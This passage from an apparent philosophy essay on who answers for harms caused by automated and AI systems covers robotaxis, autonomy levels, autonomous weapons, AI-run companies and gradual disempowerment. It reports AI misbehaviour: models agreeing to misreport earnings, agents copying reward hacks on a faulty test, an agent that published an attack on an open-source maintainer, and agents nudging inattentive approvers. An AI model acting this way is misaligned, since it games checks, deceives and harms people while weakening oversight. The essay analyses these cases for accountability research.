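Later studies compared human and machine helpers. In one, 390 people wrote instructions for the die task in ordinary language, and 975 other people and several language models carried them out. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In another, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and they asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans.

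The larger difference was in how often human and AI helpers obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human helpers complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time on the die task and 60% on the tax task. Telling a model that it must not misreport reduced cheating the most, especially when this came at the end of the user's instructions. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. But the result points to an easily overlooked safeguard in human teams, where a manager who wants something dishonest done has to find employees willing to do it, and some may refuse.

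Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more prosocial in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

Königs has a more basic objection to the argument from restraint. If an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures some bystanders, she is plainly to blame because she was careless, even though she couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do. Königs argues that responsibility gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If so, people have as much reason as before to take care.

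The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that we can tell who was careless. Königs has one engineer design, build and operate the vehicle, to set aside the problem of many hands. In a company with several teams and suppliers, carelessness may look just like bad luck unless somebody has to produce the test results and explain them. The threat of blame works only if the knowledge and forum conditions roughly hold.

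### Whether errors get corrected

The other argument about consequences can be put as follows:

1. Every automated system makes mistakes that its developers didn't expect.
2. Correcting them takes someone who hears about the mistakes, can change the system and has a reason to do so.
3. If nobody answers for the system, there is often no such person.
4. So mistakes in systems that nobody answers for tend to last longer and hurt more people.

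Robodebt and Horizon both support this, although they also show that an organisation with a name, an address and full control can ignore its mistakes for years. The conclusion describes only a tendency, since some developers correct mistakes because they care about their users or don't want to lose them.

Too much emphasis on blame can also lead people to hide their mistakes because they expect punishment. The United States has therefore let pilots report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976, through a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. This is a reason not to punish every error, but someone can still be required to answer for what happens. Airlines and aviation regulators, for example, still have to explain what they did about the problems that pilots report.

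These two arguments can't easily support an absolute veto, because restraint and correction matter for the harm they prevent. If a system prevents far more harm than its uncorrected mistakes cause, the same reasoning favours using it. The arguments could still support a firm rule for high-stakes systems. Companies are likely to overstate the benefits of what they sell, and a regulator that weighs every case separately may often get it wrong. Under a firm rule, the regulator wouldn't have to trust the company's estimate.

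### A hundred deaths or twenty

The hardest case for any veto is one in which automated cars cut yearly deaths from 100 to 20, but nobody answers for the 20. If the only thing missing is someone to blame, the case is like the malaria drug, and the conditions can still hold. The case is hard only if nobody will explain the deaths, nobody can change the software, and no court or regulator can make anyone try.

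Both vetoes forbid the cars, so an extra 80 people die each year, and whoever enforces the veto has to justify those deaths to the public. The argument from power seems to count against the veto here, because a government that bans the cars is also using power over people. If ten million people live in the area, each faces a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 with the ban and 1 in 500,000 without it. It would be hard to persuade someone to accept five times the risk just to ensure that somebody could be questioned about their death.

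A defender of the veto could reply that the government would only be failing to save the 80, not killing them, whereas it would be licensing the machines that kill the 20. Many people think this kind of difference matters. But it matters less if each person's risk goes down, because each of the 20 would have had good reason to agree to the cars beforehand.

Whether everyone's risk goes down is a separate question from how many people die. Simpson and Müller discuss it using a population of 20 million, and take the first two policies below from the philosopher James Lenman.

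| Policy | Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were, for the benefit of others. Policy G is unequal too, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think G is acceptable if H isn't available. Similarly, they would allow killer robots if the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and the risk is as low as technology can make it.

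The cars could pass or fail this test with the same totals. Suppose the original 100 deaths were 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians. If the 20 deaths are 15 people in cars and 5 pedestrians, both groups are safer. If they are 5 people in cars and 15 pedestrians, pedestrians face 50% more risk than before, and they can fairly complain even though 80 fewer people die. In the hard case, they would have nobody to complain to. Nobody would have to check whether 20 was the lowest achievable number either, so it would be difficult to know whether the second condition held.

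Suppose a death nobody answers for is as bad as *w* deaths that someone does answer for. If someone answered for all of the original 100 deaths and nobody answers for the cars' 20, the cars are better as long as 20*w* is less than 100, or *w* is less than 5. It seems extreme to regard one death that nobody answers for as worse than five that someone does.

Even that overstates the case for the veto, because no one answers for some of the deaths human drivers cause either, for example when a driver flees and the police never find them. If this was true of 10 of the original 100 deaths, the comparison is between 90 + 10*w* and 20*w*, and the cars are better unless *w* is at least 9. If it was true of 20 or more, the cars are better whatever *w* is.

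Mistakes that nobody corrects could change the result over time. If human driving got 5% safer every year and the automated cars never improved, human drivers would still take about 31 years to catch up. The greater danger is that the cars get worse, because a single bad software update could reach every car overnight, and in the hard case nobody could reverse it. The figure of 20 is therefore much less certain than it looks. This uncertainty seems a better reason to refuse the cars than that unexplained deaths are intolerable in themselves.

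### What robotaxis suggest about the conflict

Driverless taxis are the closest real example. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in four American cities, using data to January 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo's public figures to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show similar reductions, of about 90% for serious injuries and about 80% for injuries of any kind.

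These are a company's figures about its own product, and they don't yet show how many deaths the cars prevent. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, which would mean 1.6 deaths over the distance Waymo had covered. That is too few to tell an 80% reduction from luck. But the drop in injuries is large enough to take the benefit seriously, and a rule that kept such cars off the road would probably leave more people hurt.

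So far, though, nobody has had to choose between that benefit and having someone answerable for the cars. Waymo owns or controls the software, keeps detailed records of what the cars do, and can change all the cars. After its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation without needing to find an individual who had foreseen each incident, and Waymo recalled the software in December 2025.

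A company can also give a false account of what its system did. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Without the power to demand the truth and take away permits, the authorities would have had to rely on the company's account.

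Both cases suggest that the hard case leaves out the most important option, which is to have the cars and someone who answers for them. Keeping records, naming a responsible company and giving a regulator power over it are burdens, but surely far smaller ones than giving up cars that save 80 lives a year. A company that said it couldn't provide both would have to explain why. If it were merely unwilling, a government could refuse permission until it agreed, and the company would be largely responsible for the delay. A veto makes good sense as a way to demand that companies meet the conditions, but it is much harder to defend if meeting them is truly impossible and everyone would be safer with the system than without it.

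## Which kinds of automation fall below the minimum

Some kinds of automation fall below the minimum only when they are run badly, while others fall below it by definition. A government can require a robotaxi company to keep records and answer to a regulator, because the company can do both. A bank whose staff approve its lending software's refusals unread can give them more time and the right to reopen cases while still using the software. An agent with no traceable owner can't be fixed in this way, because once somebody accepts responsibility for it, it is no longer an agent of that kind.

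### A scale of autonomy

According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), engineers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade AI agents on five levels by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

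| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the research, and calls on the agent for searches and summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on certain actions |
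| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs, and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its abilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day unsupervised. So when a company says its agent acted alone, people can ask who chose to give it that autonomy.

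But a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that anyone can answer for what the agent does. Anthropic's testers had to approve every command, which leaves an agent with very little autonomy, and they still approved most of the dangerous ones. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so an agent can be at Level 1 without any person directing it.

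Their proposed test for an agent's level has a similar limit. A tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it completes enough of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, but a tester who approved every request without reading it could produce the same result as a careful one.

The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, and one by Feng and colleagues on which the "consultant" is the human.

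### Eight scenarios

The verdicts in this table come from applying the four conditions to each description. They hold only where a failure would matter, so they don't apply to a music app.

| Scenario | Verdict | Condition most at risk | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises on single decisions | Passes | Knowledge | The person deciding has no time to think, or can't safely depart from the advice |
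| A person approves every action | Fails for a long stream of small actions | Knowledge | Approvers catch most of the bad actions that testers slip in |
| A person monitors and can veto | Passes if harm develops slowly | Power | The harm is complete before anyone can react |
| An agent gets goals in advance, and people inspect its work later | Passes within tight limits | Power | The agent can do something irreversible that nobody considered beforehand |
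| Many agents instruct one another | Fails if people have tested the agents only one by one | Knowledge | Someone has tested the whole group and can stop it |
| An agent has no traceable owner | Fails by its nature | Person and forum | An identifiable person or company takes it over and can stop it |
| AI runs a company or agency under nominal human officers | Fails by its nature | Power and knowledge | The officers can explain its decisions and have overruled some |
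| A society can't reverse its dependence on AI | Fails by its nature | Power | People show that they can still replace the systems or change what they do |

Some scenarios inherently fall below the minimum because they are defined as lacking a required condition, not simply because the software is very capable.

### Advice, approval and a veto

Automated advice usually meets the minimum because a person still makes the decision and can explain it. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 agents for high-stakes work that needs expertise, partly because leaving the user out could raise questions of accountability. But advice can become a decision without any change to the software, as the court recognised for credit scores in the SCHUFA ruling.

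When people approve a long stream of actions, adding approvers doesn't help much. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, two would catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 to match the automated check's 89%. Real approvers might do worse, since people may relax when they know somebody else is checking. Feng and colleagues add that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

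Approval can still work for a few important decisions. An organisation can test its approvers by slipping known bad actions in among the real ones and counting how many of the bad ones they refuse.

A person monitoring a system with the power to veto its actions needs time to use the veto and a safe way to stop the system. An official watching benefit suspensions may have days to act, while a safety driver has seconds. At Level 5, the user's only veto is an emergency switch that ends all of the agent's activity. This is fine for an agent writing a report, but if a nurse could stop a hospital's ventilator software only by stopping the ventilators, the veto would be nearly useless.

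### Goals set in advance

An agent that works towards goals set in advance, like the research leader's correspondence agent, is roughly at Level 4 if it has to ask about certain actions, and at Level 5 if it never has to. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they think Level 5 might be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, or for work so complicated that a user's corrections would make it worse.

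A closed environment makes the power condition easier to meet because whoever closed it has already ruled out the worst outcomes. But someone has to check that the environment really is closed. The staging environment at PocketOS, for example, was not.

Work that is too complicated for users to correct may also be too complicated for them to inspect. They would then need another way to judge the results, such as load-testing a bridge that an agent designed. Without such a test, they are trusting the agent based on its record on easier work.

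The worst thing an agent can do while unsupervised matters more than how long it runs. An agent that sorts old photographs could run for a year between inspections if somebody keeps copies, while one that can send money abroad might need a limit on its first transfer.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They also pursue goals people set in advance, but nobody can undo the deaths they cause. They are the most disputed case, and for more than ten years governments have discussed them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

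A review conference of the convention ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. The conference instead assigned a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it should be binding.

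The United States preferred voluntary norms for autonomous weapons, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already covers them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and most participating governments held that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting. The headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, may slightly overstate the agreement, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

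If existing law is enough, it must already make someone answer for what such a weapon does. The most likely candidate is the commander who uses it. The argument could run:

1. A commander decides whether to launch the weapon, where, for how long, and against what kind of target.
2. A commander who knows how the weapon behaves in such conditions can foresee the kinds of mistake it might make.
3. People can fairly ask someone who launches a weapon with this knowledge why the risk was acceptable.
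4. So the commander answers for the launch, even though the weapon chose the target.

Sparrow would object that the commander didn't control the choice of target. But international law already holds commanders responsible for some crimes they didn't choose, if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing them and failed to act. That doctrine may not extend to weapons without new law, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a machine can't commit a crime. Still, it shows that a commander can be held responsible for failing to act, as well as for choosing the victim.

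The strength of the argument depends on the weapon and where it is used. Some warships have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. At sea, the captain can often tell what else is within range, and the crew can switch the gun off. But if an army sends drones with no radio link into a city for a week to find enemy fighters, the commander can't know who will be in a particular street days later and can't call the drones back.

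Even then, the commander could foresee that the drones might mistake civilians for fighters, and could have kept them on the ground. The person, power and knowledge conditions may therefore hold, and the commander may have no good answer. Launching the drones could be a war crime without creating a responsibility gap. A gap is more likely if the commander could not have known how the drones would behave, perhaps because the manufacturer hid its test results or a software update changed the drones' behavior the night before. In that case, we should ask whether the manufacturer, or whoever approved the update, can answer instead.

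The forum condition is probably the hardest to meet in war. A dead civilian's relatives may live in a country still at war with the commander's, and the commander's government holds the evidence. This is also true when soldiers kill with rifles, but soldiers are witnesses and may talk, while an autonomous weapon leaves records that its owner can keep secret.

So not all autonomous weapons inherently fall below the minimum. Armies might still use them so badly that a ban is the safest rule. A treaty could also limit where and for how long an army may use a weapon, since place and duration determine whether a commander can foresee its mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned shortly before the conference that failing to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

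### Agents that instruct one another

If one agent can be another's user, a person may give a single instruction and never deal with most of the agents that carry it out. Feng and colleagues warn that a group of only Level 5 agents may communicate very little and be hard to steer, debug and audit. It may also behave quite differently from its members on their own, so tests of single agents can mislead the people who deploy it.

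Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

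In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record usually labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty record, in the first round of teamwork | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
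| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this didn't stop other agents from copying them. The high rate in the first round came largely from telling agents, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't read it.

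Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

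The timing of warnings also mattered. In one team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the record had labelled it as accepted.

Most of this evidence comes from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. An accepted cheat had a similar effect on the other OpenAI models and on two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about any particular company's agents, but the difference between 7% and 94% is a strong reason to test agents together.

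A company that had tested its agents one by one might honestly believe that they rarely cheat. It would fail the knowledge condition even though its testing looked careful. But people wrote the sentence about acceptance and decided that passing a visible test was enough, and they can explain and change those decisions. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything. If one company runs all the agents, it can do both.

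Agents that belong to different companies are a harder case. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle on an absurd price, each company can explain its own agent, but neither could have tested the two together. A marketplace operator might be able to test them, and could then answer for how they interact. Without an operator, the companies could at least explain why they let their agents make binding deals with agents they knew nothing about. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proposed autonomy threshold doesn't show that such groups of agents must fall below the minimum, because it depends on doubtful premises.

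### Agents with no traceable owner

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent that at first seemed to have no owner published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), he describes how the agent's public activity continued for 59 hours without a break, with the attack published eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, though the activity couldn't show whether someone had told it to retaliate.

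The operator then wrote to Shambaugh, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh believes this. The operator had given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, and had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. A later post by Shambaugh, archived by Longterm Wiki, quotes the operator's usual reply when the agent mentioned a comment on its work: "you respond, dont ask me".

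The agent had an operator all along, who could have read its posts, changed its personality file or stopped it. The operator left it running for six days after the attack without explaining why. Not knowing about the attack beforehand is a weak excuse, because the operator had told the agent not to ask. The person condition failed in practice because nobody could find the operator, and the forum condition failed because the operator chose which questions to answer. The operator's anonymous apology gave the injured person no way to take the matter further.

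Some agents might have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. The owner's estate might pay compensation, but it couldn't explain what the agent was for or why nobody had arranged to switch it off.

Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing a solution from maritime law. Shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owners don't come forward to defend it, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need an address, perhaps through a public register or a cryptographic identity. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights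 and duties that societies can assign in parts where useful, and they don't claim that such an agent would be conscious or rational.

The proposal could get some victims paid and some harmful agents stopped. But a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, so its owners have a reason to come to court and explain themselves. An ownerless agent has nobody to do this, and it may have little money and several copies. Legal personhood might even make owners harder to find. If the OpenClaw agent could have been sued in its own name, its operator would have had another reason to stay anonymous.

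### Companies run by AI under nominal officers

A company can be registered and have a full board of directors even if none of them understands what it does. Suppose AI agents set a delivery company's prices, hire and dismiss its drivers, and write to its regulator. Its three directors meet once a month, read a summary the agents prepared, and sign whatever needs a signature.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar arrangement in government. Politicians might still officially make the decisions while relying on AI advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push companies in this direction, because those that keep strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive.

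If a driver asks the delivery company's directors why the company dismissed her, they can only ask the agents and repeat the answer. They resemble the loan officers who had to apologise for the bank's software, except that nobody above the directors knows any more than they do. The company still looks accountable from the outside, because the driver can sue it and a court can fine it.

Directors of ordinary companies don't know the reasons for every dismissal either. They rely on managers, whom they can question separately and who may object to an order or report it. If the directors' only information about the agents comes from the agents themselves, they can't check it. This also weakens the claim that the company itself can answer for its decisions. In List and Pettit's account, a group reaches its conclusions by combining its members' judgements, and members who only sign off on decisions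 may have no judgements to combine.

This scenario fails by definition, because officers who could explain the company's decisions and overrule them would no longer be nominal. A company could drift into it without anybody deciding that it should. One way to check whether this has happened would be to ask the directors to explain a few recent decisions without help from the agents.

### A society that can't reverse course

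Kulveit and colleagues think that a whole society could drift in the same way. Their argument, somewhat simplified, is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people to the same extent.
3. Those who keep people involved anyway will tend to lose out to those who don't.
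4. Losses in one area will cause losses in others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence politics.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them.

States that get most of their revenue from oil illustrate the second step. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxing AI profits, and if machines replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

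A bank, a hospital and a ministry could each meet the four conditions when they automate their work, and the society could still lose its ability to change course. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or any single decision being improper, and checking systems one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly conceptual, and critics doubt that the process would end with everyone losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that people would still own companies and could tax whatever AI earned. It also questions how the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would lose control unless their AI systems were working against them. On this view, a much more likely danger is that those few people end up with nearly all the power. The notes add that a gradual problem leaves time to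 respond, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might be an improvement.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. Jedlička thinks people who saw such a future coming would react long before it arrived, and their reactions could change its direction.

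This makes the scenario less likely, but opposition works best when the people who object have something to withhold. A strike has little effect on a company that doesn't need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to weaken for the same reason. People would have to act while their work was still needed, possibly before most of them feel any harm.

If power ended up with a few dozen people instead, the power condition could hold, since someone could change course. But the forum condition would fail for everybody else, because no court, parliament or public could make those few explain themselves. This outcome, which the critics consider more likely, would therefore also fall below the minimum.

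A society can depend heavily on a technology and still meet the power condition. Many people would die if a rich country lost its electricity for a year, but engineers can repair its power stations, and governments can replace coal with wind over a couple of decades. A society that relied just as heavily on AI could also meet the condition if people still knew how to replace the AI systems one by one and had the authority to do it.

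## What to do when a condition fails

An organisation that finds a failed condition in one of its own systems usually has several choices and can combine them, though a whole society may find it hard to stop relying on AI.

| Choice | What it can restore | What it leaves broken | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or refuse deployment | Nothing directly, but it gives people time to repair any condition | Claims from people already harmed | Everyone loses the system's benefits |
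| Narrow the task | Power and knowledge | Person and forum | The system becomes less useful |
| Have someone take responsibility without fault | Person, and the explanation a forum needs | Power and knowledge, if nobody ever had them | It may produce a scapegoat |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The payment a forum might order | Explanation | The insurer can pay without anyone giving reasons |
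| Joint liability | Payment, even if one company is bankrupt | Explanation | A company may pay for other companies' mistakes |
| Limited legal personality for the AI | A defendant to sue | Person | Developers can hide behind it |
| Accept the gap | Nothing | Whatever failed | The injured bear the harm alone |

### When a gap is worth filling

In Da Silva's account, people can fill a responsibility gap by doing some of what a fully responsible person would have to do, such as apologising or paying compensation. They should do so if six things are true:

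1. The harm is more than trivial.
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise.
3. Somebody can still do something about the harm.
4. Doing it would serve a purpose of holding people responsible, such as compensation or an apology.
5. There are reasons to ask a particular person or organisation to do it.
6. Nothing else would serve that purpose.

Suppose pricing software occasionally overcharges people by up to a dollar for renting a film. Finding and repaying each customer would cost more than the dollar, so Da Silva would not try to close this responsibility gap, but allows that a million such overcharges might be different.

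The fifth requirement protects people from being scapegoated. In one hypothetical case, several teams build separate parts of a diagnostic tool, and licensing rules require them to name someone responsible for its errors. A lottery picks one team, which votes for its least popular member, an assistant who did little of the work. In another case, a government allows a very useful tool onto the market only if one of its developers accepts responsibility for all the harm it does. Da Silva thinks this is unjust too, because many people would enjoy the benefits while one carried the risk.

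The sixth requirement suggests that no individual should have to compensate the victims if a public fund can. But the people who run the fund can't explain a decision they had no part in, so the victims might still need someone else to explain it.

### Delaying the system or narrowing its task

Baum and colleagues think that if people can't properly oversee a high-risk agent, even through anticipatory oversight, they should postpone using it instead of lowering the standard of oversight. They treat the decision to deploy as part of oversight, so a manager who starts an agent knowing that nobody can inspect its work has already failed as an overseer. They leave open whether starting such an agent would also breach the EU AI Act, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context.

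Delaying a system can harm the people it would help. Da Silva describes a tool that finds lung cancer early and greatly improves patients' chances, and argues that rejecting it to avoid a responsibility gap would leave far too many people ill. If the organisation announces in advance what would end the delay, such as the system passing a particular test, a temporary pause is less likely to turn into a refusal that nobody has had to defend.

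Narrowing a system's task keeps some of its benefits. In 2024, users found that MyCity, New York City's chatbot for small businesses, gave badly wrong legal advice. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that the chatbot told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The city could have limited the chatbot to finding and quoting official pages. It might still have picked the wrong page, but it couldn't have invented a law, and staff could have checked every page in advance. Its mistakes would have been easier to foresee and prevent, but this wouldn't have settled who would answer for those that remained.

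### Answering without fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a careful lorry driver who accidentally hits and kills a child. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that the driver still owes the child's parents an answer. The argument, slightly rearranged, runs:

1. The driver caused the child's death.
2. Like everyone who drives, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people.
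3. When people don't achieve what they had reason to achieve, the reason doesn't disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives the example of parents who can't take their children to the beach today and should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.
4. The driver took every reasonable precaution, but the point of the precautions was to keep people safe, and the child died. So there is still a next best thing for him to do.
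5. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be disrespectful. The next best thing includes acknowledging his part, explaining what happened, and assuring the parents that he took care.
6. The parents can therefore demand an answer, and he owes them one.

Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", borrowing "strict" from the law, where it means that fault isn't required. He offers it as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver and doesn't claim to prove it conclusively. The driver's answer can be as short as that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. The parents are entitled to hear it from him even if they already learned the facts from someone else.

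Owing an answer is different from deserving blame. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) describes a similar view, in which blame depends on how good the answer is, for example whether the person has a justification or an excuse. The lorry driver has a good excuse, so the parents can question him but shouldn't blame him. Strict liability differs from both, because a strictly liable person has to pay even if they prove they took every care.

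Kiener applies the idea to an invented crash. Carol designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when it detects a clear road, but it sometimes misclassifies a gap in the fog as one. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer because both contributed to a type of harm they had to guard against. But suppose Carol had only built a backup system, which would have crashed the car if Dan's changes to the car hadn't done so first. Then only Dan would have to answer for the crash.

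Real systems have many Carols and Dans, so Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The victims can't question everyone, and it would be arbitrary to pick a few. One solution is for somebody who already owes the victims an answer to volunteer, which gives the victims permission to start with that person. If nobody volunteers, it seems sensible to begin with the organisation that dealt with the victims, which can then call on its suppliers.

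### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

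Goetze calls the parents' connection to what their child does "moral entanglement". It arises when the boundary between one's own agency and another's is unclear. Developers of a learning system are entangled with it because they choose its training data, decide what to reward, and judge when its training is finished. If it does harm, they should apologise, explain what happened and try to fix it, even if none of them is to blame. An earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), separates accepting fault from assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A developer could assume and fulfil obligations without accepting fault.

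Both accounts use the example of the lorry driver, and both separate answering for a harm from being blamed for it. But Kiener requires a person to have contributed to the harm, while Goetze thinks even employees who had no direct role in their company's pollution can have reason to apologise for it. Goetze's view helps explain why a new chief executive should answer for a system that a predecessor bought.

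Goetze also holds that the entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to someone's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. Oddly, this seems to imply that if two programmers wrote the same code, one who saw the job only as a way to pay the rent would owe the victims less than one who was devoted to it. Goetze could reply that both have the same professional duties. That seems right, but then those duties mostly explain what the programmers owe, as they do in Kiener's account.

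### People who could not have acted otherwise

One objection is that both accounts demand answers from people who had no chance to prevent the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. The lorry driver had no such opportunity, because the driver couldn't have known that a child was about to run into the road.

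Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the driver had an earlier opportunity. He could check his brakes and keep to a safe speed, and people take such precautions because they might otherwise hurt someone. Anyone obliged to guard against a type of harm therefore had a chance to respond to the reasons against it, even if they couldn't foresee the particular accident.

The reply is convincing for people who could have taken real precautions, but much less so for the assistant whose team voted to make them responsible, or for a tester who had no say in whether the company released the product. It doesn't help Goetze much with the blameless employee either. An apology from that employee might be kind, but the victim would learn little from it, and a company shouldn't be able to meet the person condition that way.

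The reply also limits what strict answerability can repair. If someone could have taken precautions against this type of harm, the power and knowledge conditions may have held after all, at an earlier time than the one people were examining. If nobody ever could have, the reply applies to no one, and the organisation has to change the system.

### Strict liability, insurance and joint liability

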